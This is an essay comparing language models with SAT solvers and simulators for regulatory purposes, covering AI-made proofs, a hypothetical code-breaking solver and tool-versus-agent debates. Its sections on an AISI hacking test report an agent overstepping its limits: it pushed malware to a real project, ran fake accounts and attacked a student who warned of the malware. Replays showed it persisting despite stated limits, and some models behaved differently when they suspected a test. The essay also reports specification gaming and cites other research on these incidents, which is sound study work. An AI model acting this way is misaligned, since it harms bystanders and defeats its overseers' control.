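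Automation may further reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The study did not test whether novices could use the laboratory for dangerous work. Such a laboratory shifts the required expertise from the user to its operators, who may be able to refuse a request.

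### Who gains from each kind of model

Sandbrink distinguished language models, which lower the barriers to misuse, from biological design tools, which raise the limit on what the most capable groups can do. Later evidence mostly fits his distinction. A model that proposes proteins is of little use to someone who can't make and test them, just as a missile simulator is to someone without engineers and a wind tunnel. State programmes can already do so much that they may gain relatively less from these models, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement to such a programme could matter more. Learned design tools therefore help similar users to physics-based ones, but the two differ in how much they add to what those users can do, and the difference is larger for genomes than for small molecules.

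Language models may increase the number of people who attempt an attack. In the trials, they helped novices a great deal with written problems, but their effect on laboratory work was small or uncertain. Sandbrink adds that people might try because a model makes an attack seem easy, even if it isn't.

The two kinds of model are also starting to work together. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that seven language-model agents could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working on its own, has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. As agents improve, users will need less training to run specialised design tools. This applies to older software too, because an agent that can prepare the input for a learned model can probably learn to do it for Rosetta or a docking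 program.

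## Discoveries, and what a much faster solver could do

The second premise of the equal-treatment argument also says that all three kinds of tool can help people make discoveries. This is clearly true of solvers and simulators, since mathematicians and physicists were making discoveries with them long before language models could do research.

### Discoveries made with solvers and a simulator

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer to a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². Can someone colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple has only one colour? To put this to a SAT solver, give each number a variable that is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then becomes

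(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

which requires at least one red number and at least one blue one. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour that many numbers. The team split the problem into about a million smaller ones and solved them in two days on 800 processors. The certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check, took up about 200 terabytes.

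Three years later, Heule and three colleagues settled the last case of Keller's conjecture. If identical square tiles cover an endless floor, at least two must share a whole edge. In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that the same holds for cubes in any number of dimensions. By 2002 mathematicians had proved this for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more. Earlier work had reduced the seven-dimensional case to a finite question, whether a certain network contains 128 points that all connect to each other. Heule's team used symmetry to shrink the search, and 40 computers then took about half an hour to show that Keller was right in seven dimensions.

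Simulation has produced surprises of a different kind. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used a computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of weights joined by springs whose pull was not quite proportional to their stretch. They started the chain in one simple pattern of vibration and expected the energy to spread evenly over all possible patterns. Instead, the energy spread to only a few, and then nearly all of it returned to the first. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal used further simulations to trace the effect to waves that keep their shape when they pass through each other, which they named solitons. Engineers now study solitons in optical fibres.

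### The AI results of late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. *Open No More* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, judges that theoretical computer science advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), OpenAI tried its latest internal model on about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of heavy computing for each one solved. The model therefore solved roughly one problem in ten. OpenAI provided computer-checked proofs for only some of the results and retracted one, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

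One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns equations such as

x − y = 1, y − z = 1, x − z = 1,

where each variable is 0, 1 or 2 and the arithmetic wraps around after 2. The first two equations give x − z = 2, so no choice satisfies all three, but it is easy to satisfy two. The conjecture is about much larger systems, whose variables can take many more values. Even if some choice satisfies 99% of the equations, it says, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, locates the main innovation in a new way of encoding information.

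On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He had worked on it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

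These discoveries differ in how the work was divided between people and tools.

| Discovery | Who chose the problem | Who put it in the tool's terms | Who found the main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | Heule's team, from Graham's question | Heule's team | People planned the search, and the solver carried it out |
| Keller's conjecture | Heule's team, from Keller's question | Mathematicians, over decades | People made the problem finite, and the solver settled it |
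| Vibrating chain | Fermi's group | Tsingou, who wrote the program | The simulation gave the surprise, and people explained it |
| Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI, from a question Subhash Khot posed in 2002 | Little encoding, since most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt | OpenAI's model |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, from Riemann's question of 1859 | Lean users wrote the formal statement, and Claude and Alpöge the proof | Alpöge and Claude |

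People chose the problem in every case, but the language models did more of the work after that than the solvers did. Mathematicians working on Keller's conjecture had to find a finite question whose answer would settle the infinite one before a solver could help. OpenAI's model could start from the problem as mathematicians state it.

The amount of human guidance varied even among the AI results. In August, Claude raised the share of a certain set of numbers known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. TechSpot reports that the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "keep going". The full proof, by contrast, took months of expert guidance. Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied many of the later steps. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage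 (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success is due partly to skill with AI and partly to better models and more computing.

Language models now also do most of the encoding. When Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. That line still has to be right, because if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, Lean will verify a proof of something else, as Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). The Riemann proof avoided this risk because experts had already written and vetted the formal statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

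A proof can be checked without being understood. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, and it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. The 200-terabyte certificate is no easier to read, and a reader who tries will learn less from it because it mostly records dead ends.

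Other kinds of software can therefore make discoveries too, but with machine learning one tool can now take a question in ordinary mathematical language, find an approach and write out the formal version.

### A solver that settles any SAT problem quickly

Today's solvers are limited because they take too long on some problems. Suppose somebody wrote one that could solve any SAT problem in a time that grew only modestly with the size of the formula. It would contain no training data or fitted parameters, and it would accept only true/false formulas.

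The owner of a much faster solver could break most modern encryption. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits using a secret key of at least 128 bits. An attacker often knows part of a message, such as a standard opening. They could write the cipher as a formula with a variable for each bit of the key, fill in the known text and its scrambled version, and use the solver to find a key that turns one into the other. A second known block would rule out keys that fit the first by chance. Without such a solver, a computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

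The same method would break public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. If the product is 91, the attacker asks the solver for whole numbers p and q, both greater than 1, with p × q = 91, and gets 7 and 13. Real products have hundreds of digits, but the formula for multiplying the primes is still a manageable size. The method works against any system in which a computer can quickly check whether a private key matches a public one. It fails against a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, because for every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text.

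The same solver could find proofs. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof fairly quickly, so a mathematician could represent each character of an unknown proof by a few variables, translate the checker into a formula and require that it accept the proof. The solver would then return a proof of up to, say, a million characters or report that no proof that short exists. The seven Millennium Prize Problems carry a prize of $1 million each, and one is whether P = NP, that is, whether a fast method exists for every problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win $7 million, because they could use the method to solve the other six.

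The solver could also learn from data. Suppose an alarm has a door sensor and a window sensor, and somebody has recorded three cases:

| Door open | Window open | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | silent |
| yes | no | sounds |
| no | yes | sounds |

The user asks for a circuit made of "and", "or" and "not" gates that matches all three rows. A circuit with no gates fails, because copying either sensor gets a row wrong. With one gate allowed, the solver returns "door or window". This circuit also predicts that the alarm sounds when both are open, a case that nobody recorded. For larger sets of data, the user would lower the gate limit until the solver found no solution. A small circuit that fits many examples has probably captured a real pattern, because there are too few small circuits for one to fit so much data by luck. Finding such a circuit is a form of machine learning, although no training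 program adjusts any weights.

The prediction can still be wrong. The alarm might stay silent when both are open, though that would require a larger circuit. Only another observation can settle the question, as with the foam behind the car bumper.

Theorists would say that a solver taking n¹⁰⁰ steps for n variables works "quickly", because 100 is a fixed power. But it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for ten variables, while trying every combination takes 1,024. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow notes that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that solvers and neural networks could still do well on the problems people care about even if P does not equal NP.

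### Five worlds

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, none of which anyone could rule out. In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as good holds, and the solver above exists. In Heuristica, some SAT problems are hard, but they are also hard to find, so a solver works on nearly everything that comes up. In Pessiland, people can easily produce hard problems, but not together with their solutions. Pessiland has neither a good general solver nor secure encryption, because a secret key is the solution to a problem that its owner wants to be hard for others. In Minicrypt, people who already share a key can communicate secretly, but public-key encryption is impossible. In Cryptomania, public-key encryption works too. Most cryptographers hope and believe that we live in Cryptomania.

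Heuristica is the important case for regulation because a solver there would be almost as dangerous as one in Algorithmica. An attacker only needs a method that works on the keys people actually use, even if it fails on others.

Fortnow's "Optiland" is a sixth possibility, in which machine learning brings most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption stays secure. He writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. If so, machine learning and a much faster solver would lead to many of the same discoveries, and presumably to some of the same harms, despite their very different methods.

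### Capability, method and the work of specification

The thought experiment suggests that danger depends on what a tool can do, not how it works. A rule that applied only to programs with fitted parameters would exempt the perfect solver, even though that solver could expose bank transfers and military messages around the world. Supporters of the equal-treatment argument can use this example against laws that single out machine learning by name. However, it supports equal duties only for tools with similar capabilities, and today's solvers are far less capable than the imagined one.

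The inference also has to account for the fact that even a perfect solver would need somebody to state each problem as a formula. This would do little to protect encryption, because the standards are public and one programmer could write the translation and share it with everyone, as Felten predicted for other restrictions. Problems in formal mathematics would be nearly as easy to state, because Lean's library already contains the statements of many theorems.

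Much harmful work has no such formula. Nobody can write down the conditions under which an argument persuades a particular person or a new molecule is poisonous. To use the solver on these problems, a user would first need a way to check answers, and finding one is most of the difficulty.

The solver could do part of the specification work by learning. Its owner could supply a vast library of text and ask for the smallest circuit that predicts the next word. The circuit might take requests in ordinary language, much as a language model does, and help people write formulas for the solver. The owner would need an enormous formula and a solver fast enough to handle it, and the circuit's information would still be limited to what the text contained or implied. But a powerful enough solver could greatly reduce the work of specifying problems for it. A measure of capability should therefore include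 how much a given user can get done with the tool, taking into account the work of explaining to it what they want.

Fortnow would welcome a practical proof that P = NP. He thinks it would help cure diseases and solve other hard problems "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". Gasarch doubts that civilisation would get through the resulting period of broken encryption in good shape. Fortnow's contrast with LLMs is fair for a solver that only returns keys and proofs. It is weaker for a solver that learns, because a circuit fitted to human writing could be as hard to understand as a neural network.

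### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI models took a step towards a faster solver, at least in theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition joins at most three variables with "or". The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above zero. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), a method from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.694n). Later methods lowered the 0.694 further, but never to zero.

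OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the hypothesis with a method that takes 2^o(n) steps. Here o(n), read "little o of n", stands for any quantity whose share of n shrinks toward zero as n grows. One example is n/log₂ n, which is a tenth of n when n is about 1,000 and a twentieth when n is about a million.

Even a much faster solver could need an enormous number of steps. If a solver took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, a problem with 10,000 variables would need about 2^750, since log₂ n is about 13.3. That is far fewer than 2^10,000, or the 2^6,940 of the 1985 method, but a machine that had performed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2^118.

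The bound that OpenAI proved is weaker than this illustration. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent as a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n),

plus a smaller factor for the size of the formula. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 10,000 variables is about 10,200, which is worse than trying every combination. It falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, which approaches the number of atoms in the observable universe. The actual method takes even longer to pay off. Szeider calculated that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the method practical solvers use.

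The result does not speed up every problem that people can translate into SAT, because translation can add variables. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through 100 towns. A known method takes roughly 2^100 steps. If the translation produced a formula with 100^2, or 10,000, variables, even the illustrative solver would need 2^750 steps. Fortnow notes that, for this reason, the new algorithm gives nothing new for such routing problems.

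The refutation therefore makes no encryption easier to break. Its main effect is on theory, where researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments rely on a false assumption, though their conclusions may still be true.

A general learned model found a 3-SAT algorithm that decades of work on solvers had not produced. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

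### Which tools help which

Machine learning has improved other algorithms too, usually without immediate practical effect. OpenAI's October release included a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from the record of about n^2.371 that Google DeepMind set in August. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved the new exponent optimal. Simulators and neural networks spend much of their time on such multiplications, but overhead that the exponent leaves out can make a method with a better exponent slower on tables of any realistic size.

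An Anthropic model supplied the key idea for another record, on finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the new method takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n². With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the running time, even if each step takes no longer than before. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects people who understand the ideas to find some.

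Aaronson also noticed that OpenAI's list contained no cryptography. According to his sources, AI companies have quietly begun to investigate whether their latest models can break important cryptographic systems. One possible target is lattice cryptography, which governments are adopting because quantum computers could eventually break RSA. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of these systems depends on it being hard to find grid points close to a given position. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but cryptographers assume it is because years of work have produced no practical way to break the systems in use. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, chose a backup called HQC that relies on a different mathematical problem, in case somebody finds a weakness in lattice cryptography.

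If a learned model found such a weakness, it would undermine the comforting part of Optiland, in which machine learning finds cures and proofs without breaking encryption. The model could search for a flaw in one particular system without having a fast method for every problem in NP, and such a flaw might exist even if P does not equal NP.

Older tools also help machine learning. Simulators generate training data for learned models, which can then give approximate answers much faster. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, by having it attempt many problems and checking the results with Lean. Without such a checker, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust 17 million lines that nobody had read.

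The exchange is unequal, however. Solvers, simulators and proof checkers give language models reliable answers to questions that somebody has already made precise. Language models can make the questions precise, write the input for these older tools and sometimes invent better algorithms for the tools to use. A SAT solver could in principle search for a better way to train a neural network, but somebody would first have to define "better" and describe the possible methods in true/false variables. A researcher can ask a language model for the same thing in a sentence, though the answer may be poor.

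## Tools that answer and systems that act

The equal-treatment argument assumes that a general-purpose tool gives an answer and a person does the rest. That assumption fails if the program itself acts, which here means that it chooses and carries out steps that have effects outside itself. A SAT solver chooses between exam timetables but doesn't book any rooms, and a printer carries out steps but doesn't choose them. An agent that compares flights, picks one and pays for it does both.

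This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the program. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI system could cause even catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile. They look instead at what a system can do, what people permit it to do and what safeguards surround it.

### Optimisers that take instructions literally

People often worry that machine learning will pursue a badly stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Solvers do this too, as the bracket with a negative thickness showed. Suppose a hospital uses a solver to find the cheapest weekly nursing rota in which nobody works more than 40 hours. The solver returns an empty rota, which meets that condition and costs nothing. The hospital then adds the condition that every eight-hour shift must have a nurse. The solver may now give one nurse five shifts in a row, which meets both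 conditions but keeps her on duty for 40 hours without a break.

Programs that search for good designs by testing them in a simulator can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected cases from dozens of researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). The programs make random changes to a set of designs, keep those with the best scores and repeat. In one case, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move quickly. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

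In another case, Robert Feldt used a computer search to look for a way to brake landing aircraft with a cable while putting as little force on them as possible. The search soon found solutions that looked almost perfect. They applied a force that would have broken a real aircraft apart, but the number was too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero.

A third program repaired faulty software by editing its code. The researchers scored each repair by comparing the software's output with a file of correct answers. One version deleted the file, so there was nothing left to compare, and received a good score. This program had not learned from data, yet it affected something outside the software it was meant to repair.

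Optimising an objective too literally is therefore no reason to single out machine learning. But in all these failures, the program could choose only from a small range of options that somebody had defined in advance. The rota solver could only assign nurses to shifts, and Feldt's search could only change how the brake worked. Neither could have contacted the hospital's suppliers or edited the aircraft's safety manual. An agent with internet access has a far larger range of possible actions, which nobody has listed.

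### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network that AISI had built. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

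*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 failed to reach the data by the permitted routes. A machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for a project from which that machine might be downloading software, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It then submitted a malicious change to the project's code. If the maintainer had accepted the change and the machine had installed it, Mythos 5 would have had a way into the machine. Anyone able to exploit the malicious code could also have gotten into the computers of real users who installed it.

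Mythos 5 also created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the change. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and the agent used a second account to try to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

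The test conditions contributed to this behaviour. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules. But AISI notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. No agent tried to break out of the isolated environment AISI ran it in. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates apply only to an unusual set-up that ordinary customers can't reproduce.

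### What the replays found

AISI left out the condition "do not attack strangers", just as the hospital in the nursing rota example left out the condition about rest. If this omission fully explained the problem, adding the condition should have solved it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated realistic replies from the internet, so that nobody could be harmed.

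When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly after about four such additions, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The rota solver has no information about tiredness, so adding a condition fixes the problem. Mythos 5 could state the missing condition correctly and still act in ways that broke it. A user who relies on a language model to fill in what they forgot to say needs it to apply that knowledge while it works, and a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that it will.

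The model's written reasoning gives some idea of how this happened. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and supported this with weak evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it is caused by training that rewards finished tasks, but they had no access to the training details. A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable guide to what produces its behaviour.

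The problem occurred in more than one model and more than one scenario. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
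| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave the right reason, that the attack was out of scope or harmful, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in a situation that didn't look like a test. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the replies it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave better in a situation it believed was real.

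Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. According to Constantin, it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not act as its developers intended, and reported that newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. Given what AISI found about models that suspect they are being tested, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An outside partner had built all four tests and told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. These false instructions make the attacks easier to excuse. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident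 as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though the search covered internal tests and training, where most models could not reach outside systems.

At least one similar case happened outside testing. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic (2026) calls this a real-world warning sign. The personal attack did much less damage than a successful cyberattack could have, but no tester had removed the agent's safeguards or set it an impossible task.

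### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

People were arguing about whether AI should act at all long before these agents existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives.

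Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or ask for another. He thought that even an extremely capable AI could work this way, and that it would be much safer than an agent because a person would look at each plan before anyone acted on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a plan could be too complicated for its reader to foresee the consequences. This is a serious problem for very capable systems, because few people could spot one harmful step in a plan of ten thousand as easily as a driver can see that a route goes through a lake.

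The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools were safer, people would turn them into agents, partly because agents are worth more money. For example, a trading program that waits for a person to approve each purchase will lose to one that buys within a millisecond.

He also argued that agents can become better at the intellectual work itself, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which other programs to use. In the steel bracket example, a language model that only answers can propose a shape, but an engineer then has to enter it into a simulator and report the stresses back to the model. A model connected to the simulator can try 200 shapes overnight and use each result to choose the next.

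Gwern has largely turned out to be right. Developers now sell agents that write software, and some let them work for hours without supervision. Users can also turn a model into an agent without its maker's help, using a short program that sends the model's replies to a computer's command line, returns the results to the model and repeats. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can write such a program, so the maker can't guarantee that a model intended only as a tool will remain one.

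But Gwern described incentives, and people can resist them if they accept slower work. Many coding agents can ask for permission before each command. If a task takes 300 commands and a person spends ten seconds on each, the checking takes 50 minutes. That may be acceptable for a change to a bank's payment system but excessive for a holiday photo album. The person may also stop reading after the first 50 commands and approve the rest out of habit, in which case the system is effectively acting on its own.

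### A solver connected to machinery

A defender of equal treatment can object that a solver also acts if somebody connects it to machinery. American electricity grid operators, for example, run optimisation programs every few minutes and send the results to power stations as instructions. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes when faulty trading software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, a failure that did not require machine learning. On this view, the danger comes from the connection, and the duties should fall on whoever makes it.

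This is partly right. An agent that can only read files is much less dangerous than the same agent with a credit card. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without the internet access that AISI provided, and AISI responded to the incident by tightening that access and monitoring its tests as they run.

However, a grid optimiser can send only a narrow range of instructions. It might set a particular power station's output anywhere between 100 and 300 megawatts. A bad formula could waste fuel or cause a blackout, but engineers can list in advance every instruction the program can send and block the unsafe ones. An internet connection can carry any message to anyone. Connecting a SAT solver to it would achieve nothing, because the solver can't turn the goal "get the data" into a search for projects on GitHub. Somebody would have to write the possible steps and their effects as a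 formula, and would therefore have thought of the attack themselves.

AISI's simulated exercises are more direct evidence that an agent's internet connection explains only part of the risk it poses. Every model faced the same 100 scenarios, yet the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60%. Some of that variation may be due to some models suspecting a test, but that suspicion is also a property of the model. The risk of connecting an agent to the internet therefore depends heavily on how its maker trained it, and the person who connects it has few ways to inspect that training.

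The danger of an agent thus comes from a combination of properties. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise list several, including using external tools, working in many fields and carrying out long sequences of actions, and say that none of them is enough for catastrophe on its own. They add that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, as the missile designers' use of simulators illustrates.

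### Models that operate the other tools

The connection can also run from one kind of tool to another. Xi Ye and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, had a language model translate word problems into conditions for an SMT solver. Given "Ann is twice as old as Ben, and their ages add up to 36", the model writes

a = 2b and a + b = 36,

and the solver returns a = 24 and b = 12. On several sets of reasoning problems, this worked better than asking the model to reason in words alone. The solver makes no slips in the arithmetic, and the user never sees a formula. But if the model writes b = 2a by mistake, the solver will give Ann's age as 12, and nothing in the output will look wrong.

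Simulators are harder to operate, because a language model has to describe a shape, a mesh, the materials and the forces in the program's own commands. *FEABench*, a benchmark by Nayantara Mudur and colleagues (2025), tests how well language models solve engineering problems using COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element simulator. With the best method, 88% of the model's commands ran without an error. That is weak evidence that the answers were right, since commands that place a shelf's load at the wrong end of its bracket also run without an error. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

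Weapons laboratories have also begun to combine the tools. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, would use one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Also in 2025, Livermore, where John Hallquist had written DYNA3D, described AI agents that help design fusion experiments. A designer makes a request in ordinary language, a language model turns it into input files for one of the laboratory's simulation codes, and other software runs the simulations on a supercomputer. Livermore's fusion research helps it maintain nuclear weapons as well as study fusion energy.

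These announcements don't show how much the models have contributed to weapons work. The laboratories already had experts who could write the input files by hand, so the main gain may be that those experts can explore more designs. A less experienced team might gain more from the same combination, since it has fewer people who can run such codes, but it would still lack the test data needed to trust the results.

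### Dividing the credit between two tools

When a person uses a language model to run a simulator, it is hard to tell which tool made them more dangerous. Suppose a small team has a 1% chance of completing a harmful project with neither tool. The simulator alone raises the chance to only 2%, because the team can barely operate it, and the language model alone raises it to 3%. With both, the chance is 10%, because the model prepares the simulator's input and the team can use the simulator to find the model's bad designs.

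Together the tools add 9 percentage points. How many of those points belong to each tool depends on which one the team gets first.

| Order | Added by the simulator | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator first | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Model first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

The last row uses a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The simulator adds 1 point on its own and the model adds 2. The other 6 points appear only when the team has both, and the rule splits them equally. That gives the simulator 1 + 3 = 4 points and the model 2 + 3 = 5.

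An equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the team's situation makes it the correct one. Analysts who measure marginal risk would give 8 points to the language model, because it is the newer tool, and 1 to the simulator. The order may be reversed for a Russian radar factory, whose engineers can download an open language model today but have trouble getting a licensed copy of an American simulator. A smuggled simulator would then be the new tool and get 7 points.

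The answer also changes with the user. Suppose a team of experienced engineers has a 20% chance of success with neither tool, 40% with the simulator, 22% with the model and 45% with both. The simulator adds 20 points if it is added first and 23 if it is added second, an average of 21.5. The model adds 2 points if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, an average of 3.5. The simulator is by far the more dangerous tool for this team, whereas the model was slightly more dangerous for the small team. Which tool is worse therefore depends on who is using the tools, for what, and what they already have.

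A government that wants to prevent the harm needs to know how far the chance would fall if it kept one of the tools away from the small team, and it may not need to divide the credit between them. The chance drops from 10% to 2% without the model, and to 3% without the simulator. An agency that controlled models could claim to have removed 8 percentage points of risk, and one that controlled simulators could claim 7. If both succeeded, their claims would add up to 15 points, although the two tools together had added only 9.

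## What the maker can foresee, see and refuse

A government that wants to stop a tool from helping dangerous people often needs the maker's cooperation. The third premise of the equal-treatment argument is that the maker has little to offer, because it cannot foresee or control what people do with a general-purpose tool. This premise covers several separate abilities. A maker may know what its tool can do but not who is using it, or may see what a customer is doing but be unable to stop them.

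### Certificates and validation

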